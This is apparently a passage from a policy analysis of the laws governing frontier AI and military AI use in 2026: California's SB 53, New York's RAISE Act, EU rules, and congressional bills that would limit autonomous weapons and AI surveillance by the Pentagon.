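California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), these companies must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and review it at least once a year. If a company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

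The duty to comply lets the state enforce what used to be a voluntary document. California's attorney general can seek penalties, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Another law firm, ZwillGen, puts the maximum at $1 million per violation. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that lawmakers had cut that maximum from $10 million. They also exempted misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Even if a $1 million fine were certain, it would take only half a percent off the $200 million gain in the earlier invented example. The embarrassment of a lawsuit would probably deter the company more than the fine.

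SB 53 barely covers the limits that Anthropic and the Department fought over. The frameworks it requires must address catastrophic risk, which the act defines as the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident, of a kind the act lists, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Mass surveillance need not cause either harm. A fully autonomous weapon could kill more than 50 people, and the listed incidents include violent conduct without meaningful human oversight. But the act excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, including the Department's lawful use of such a weapon.

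The companies' own frameworks have the same gap. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares 12 frameworks. They cover dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research, but none lists a government's use of a model to choose targets or to watch its own residents.

Another part of SB 53 requires a company that releases a new frontier model to publish a transparency report that includes, in the words of the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on use". Over time these reports will give outsiders a dated record of the public rules. But a term in one customer's contract is not generally applicable, so Anthropic would not have had to report the waivers it was ready to grant for GenAI.mil.

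A company could arguably bind itself further under SB 53 by writing its limits on weapons and surveillance into its framework. The attorney general could then argue that breaching those limits violated the duty to comply with the framework, and the company would have to publicly justify loosening them. Anthropic has instead kept its voluntary promises separate from its legal duties. In December 2025 it published a different framework for complying with SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. It explained its rewrite of that policy in February 2026, but California law may not have required the explanation.

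### New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, it concerns catastrophic harm, so it has much the same gap.

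The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. One measure, which METR quotes, requires signatories to define tiers of risk that "are measurable". Amodei's condition about reliability would not meet that requirement. Fines under the Act are far larger than California's, at up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. However, the Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Companies also make many of their disclosures to regulators rather than the public, so outsiders would have less to check.

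### Bills that would limit the military itself

Congress can bind the Department directly, which would make it matter much less whether any one company keeps its limits. So far, Congress has mostly required information. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) traces these requirements through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. The Department must report annually until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Under the most recent act, it must also tell the defence committees within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09, its own policy on autonomous weapons, and give an unclassified reason. Congress can therefore learn of a waiver only after the Department has granted it.

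In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). "Congress is behind in putting left and right limits on the use of AI," she said, as MeriTalk reported. The bill would prohibit the Department from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and would prohibit lethal force by autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision".

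That phrase is close to the vague one in the directive, so a weapon might still choose its own targets. For all other AI in autonomous weapons, the bill requires consistency with the directive "dated January 25, 2023". Because the bill specifies that version, Hegseth could not loosen the requirement by rewriting the directive, although he could loosen OpenAI's clause on human control that way.

The Secretary could waive the weapons rule for one system for up to a year, and the bill sets no limit on renewals. He would have to certify personally that extraordinary circumstances required the waiver. He would also have to certify that the system was no more likely than trained human operators to produce "a result inconsistent with commander intent", and to give Congress the test results.

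The bill therefore sets a standard of reliability, which Amodei did not, but it is the human standard, which allowed 200 times as many errors as the strict one in the earlier invented example. The Secretary would judge whether his own Department's weapon met it. Only departures from what the commander wanted would count as errors under the standard. A weapon that perfectly carried out an unlawful attack on a commander's orders could still meet it, so the standard does not address Amodei's worry about who could refuse an order to an army of drones.

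More bills followed in June and July. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would restrict AI in fully autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance and nuclear weapons. Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reported that no other lawmaker had signed on to it and that she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the defence bill. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026) uses the Pentagon's broad definition of an autonomous weapon, which includes weapons that an operator supervises. In the House, Don Beyer's *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026) would require "appropriate levels of human command responsibility".

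The annual defence bill had the best chance of becoming law, because Congress nearly always passes it. Slotkin expected her text to go into the Senate committee's draft. "Base text means there's [bipartisan] agreement," she said in NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. In the end, the committee mostly followed a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and added large parts of Kelly's bill, according to the Arms Control Association.

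The committee's version is more specific than the directive in some useful ways. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the system would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets, which investigators could examine after a mistake. The Department would also have to track failures and near misses. But the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House version would mainly require the Department to update its directive.

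| Measure | Autonomous weapons | Domestic surveillance | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Requires "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision"; one-year waivers | Bans AI monitoring without an individual legal basis, whatever the source of the data | Introduced in March; not law |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Restricts AI in fully autonomous weapons | Restricts AI surveillance | Introduced in June; not law |
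| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (Kelly) | Requires human judgment in the use of force | Mainly concerns weapons | Sent to committee in June; parts went into the Senate defence bill |
| Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act (Beyer) | Requires "human command responsibility" | Mainly concerns weapons | Introduced in July; not law |
| Senate committee's defence bill | Requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and a way to stop the weapon | Limits AI monitoring, less specifically than Slotkin's bill | Approved by the committee in June; not law |
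| House defence bill | Tells the Pentagon to update its directive | Leaves more to the Pentagon | Passed by the House by October; not law |
| Defence act for fiscal year 2026 | Requires notice of waivers | No limit comparable to Slotkin's | In force |

Cooper and Burke (2026) recorded in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defense authorization bill, while the Senate's had got only as far as the committee. A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December and includes a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. The Senate committee's wording on weapons may therefore have changed in negotiations. Bills that have not become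 law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Bought data

In April 2024, before the dispute over Claude, the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying many records that they would otherwise need a court's permission to obtain. The Senate never voted on it. *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed in March with a brief supporting Anthropic, argues that federal statutes still do not prohibit such purchases.

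Under Slotkin's bill, the Department could still buy data, but it could not use AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without "an individualized, articulable legal basis". This limit would apply "regardless of the origin of the data used", whether the Department had bought the records, collected them or received them from another agency.

OpenAI's amended contract might let a unit search the location records of five million phones for one foreign agent, as in the earlier example. Under Slotkin's bill, the unit would need a legal basis specific to each person whose movements the model tracked, and it could hardly have one for five million people. Government lawyers might argue that sorting records does not count as tracking until an analyst looks at a particular person. They could also claim a "legal basis" without a warrant or a judge's approval, because the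 term requires neither.

Another Senate bill, which MeriTalk describes, would stop the Department from using AI to acquire personal data "in violation of federal privacy protections". If the ACLU is right that federal statutes allow the purchases, this wording would do little to stop them. Its restrictions, unlike those in Slotkin's bill, would also cover support that the Department gives to other federal agencies. Slotkin's bill binds only the Department of Defense, so the FBI or the immigration service could still run the same search with its own model.

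Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) says that the Senate committee's defence bill would ban AI from monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting individuals in the United States. The Arms Control Association judged the bill's protections less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals. Both can be right, because a ban can be broad but vaguely worded, which leaves more for the Department to interpret.

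### The case for leaving the limits to Congress

A company's refusal binds only that company, but a statute would apply to all suppliers, so none would lose business to a less scrupulous rival for observing the limit. A statute would also narrow what existing contracts allow, because an "any lawful use" term permits only what the law permits. If Congress banned AI analysis of purchased data, every supplier with that term would have the limit in its contract the same day, including companies that never asked for one.

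A statute also addresses the Department's complaint about unelected executives, and Amodei wanted Congress to set the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote to the armed services committees in June that service members should hold final authority over lethal autonomous weapons. The group noted that Vice President J.D. Vance had recently called for people to keep control of life-and-death decisions. The limit therefore has support outside the Democratic Party, though most of the bills' sponsors are Democrats.

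Congress may also set looser limits than Anthropic's. Slotkin's bill comes close to Anthropic's position on surveillance, but none of the main proposals on weapons clearly bans the fully autonomous weapons that Anthropic refuses to supply. If the Senate committee's wording became law, Anthropic could keep its limit, but it would have a weaker public case for refusing what Congress had just approved.

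### Who could enforce a statute, and how it could fail

Slotkin's bill contains no penalty and gives nobody a right to sue. People who suspected the Department of watching them might still go to court, but they would have to show that it probably had. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was certain to intercept their communications. In its brief, the ACLU calls enforcement of the existing protections weak.

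Congress would therefore be the main enforcer, since it controls the Department's money. One section of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the committee's defence bill, would use this power on a small scale by restricting the Air Force secretary's travel funds until Congress receives a briefing about a laboratory project. Congress could similarly restrict the travel funds of a defence secretary who failed to report a waiver. It could also forbid the Department to spend money on a banned use. Officials who knowingly broke that rule could then face criminal penalties under a separate law on federal spending.

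Any Congress can repeal a limit that an earlier one enacted, and the annual defence bill gives it a chance each year to weaken one. A president might also argue that a restriction on weapons interferes with the commander-in-chief's powers, although the Constitution lets Congress make rules for the armed forces. Still, a law is harder to undo than a company pledge like Google's, which the company removed by editing a web page. Repeal takes a public text, votes in both chambers and normally the president's signature.

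Exceptions are probably a greater danger than repeal. A critic named González told Responsible Statecraft that it was "misleading" to suggest the proposed legislation would "prohibit" the military's use of AI. That criticism fits the weapons rules, which mostly set who must approve a use and how carefully, better than it fits Slotkin's surveillance rule, which has no waiver. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) also concludes that the Senate proposals leave important gaps in protecting civilians.

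Congress is slow, too. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 gave the Department until June 2027 to write a framework for assessing its AI models, and until January 2028 to assess the major ones. Basumallik and colleagues note that the dispute with Anthropic and the president's June order on military AI both came within about six months of the act. The act counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the Department use it each year, so a targeting tool for a small unit might not be assessed. The act also set a deadline of 1 April 2026 for a committee on advanced AI, but at the end of June there was no public information on whether the Department had met it.

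A bipartisan Senate bill from October would create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors, along with voluntary guidance (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The reports could help Congress learn of a prohibited use that the Department had not mentioned, but they would not stop it.

Delay is worst for laws that regulate the technology in detail. A required error rate or list of tests may be out of date within a year. A ban on a use can last much longer because it doesn't depend on how the model works. Slotkin's rule on surveillance, for example, would cover kinds of data that nobody sells yet.
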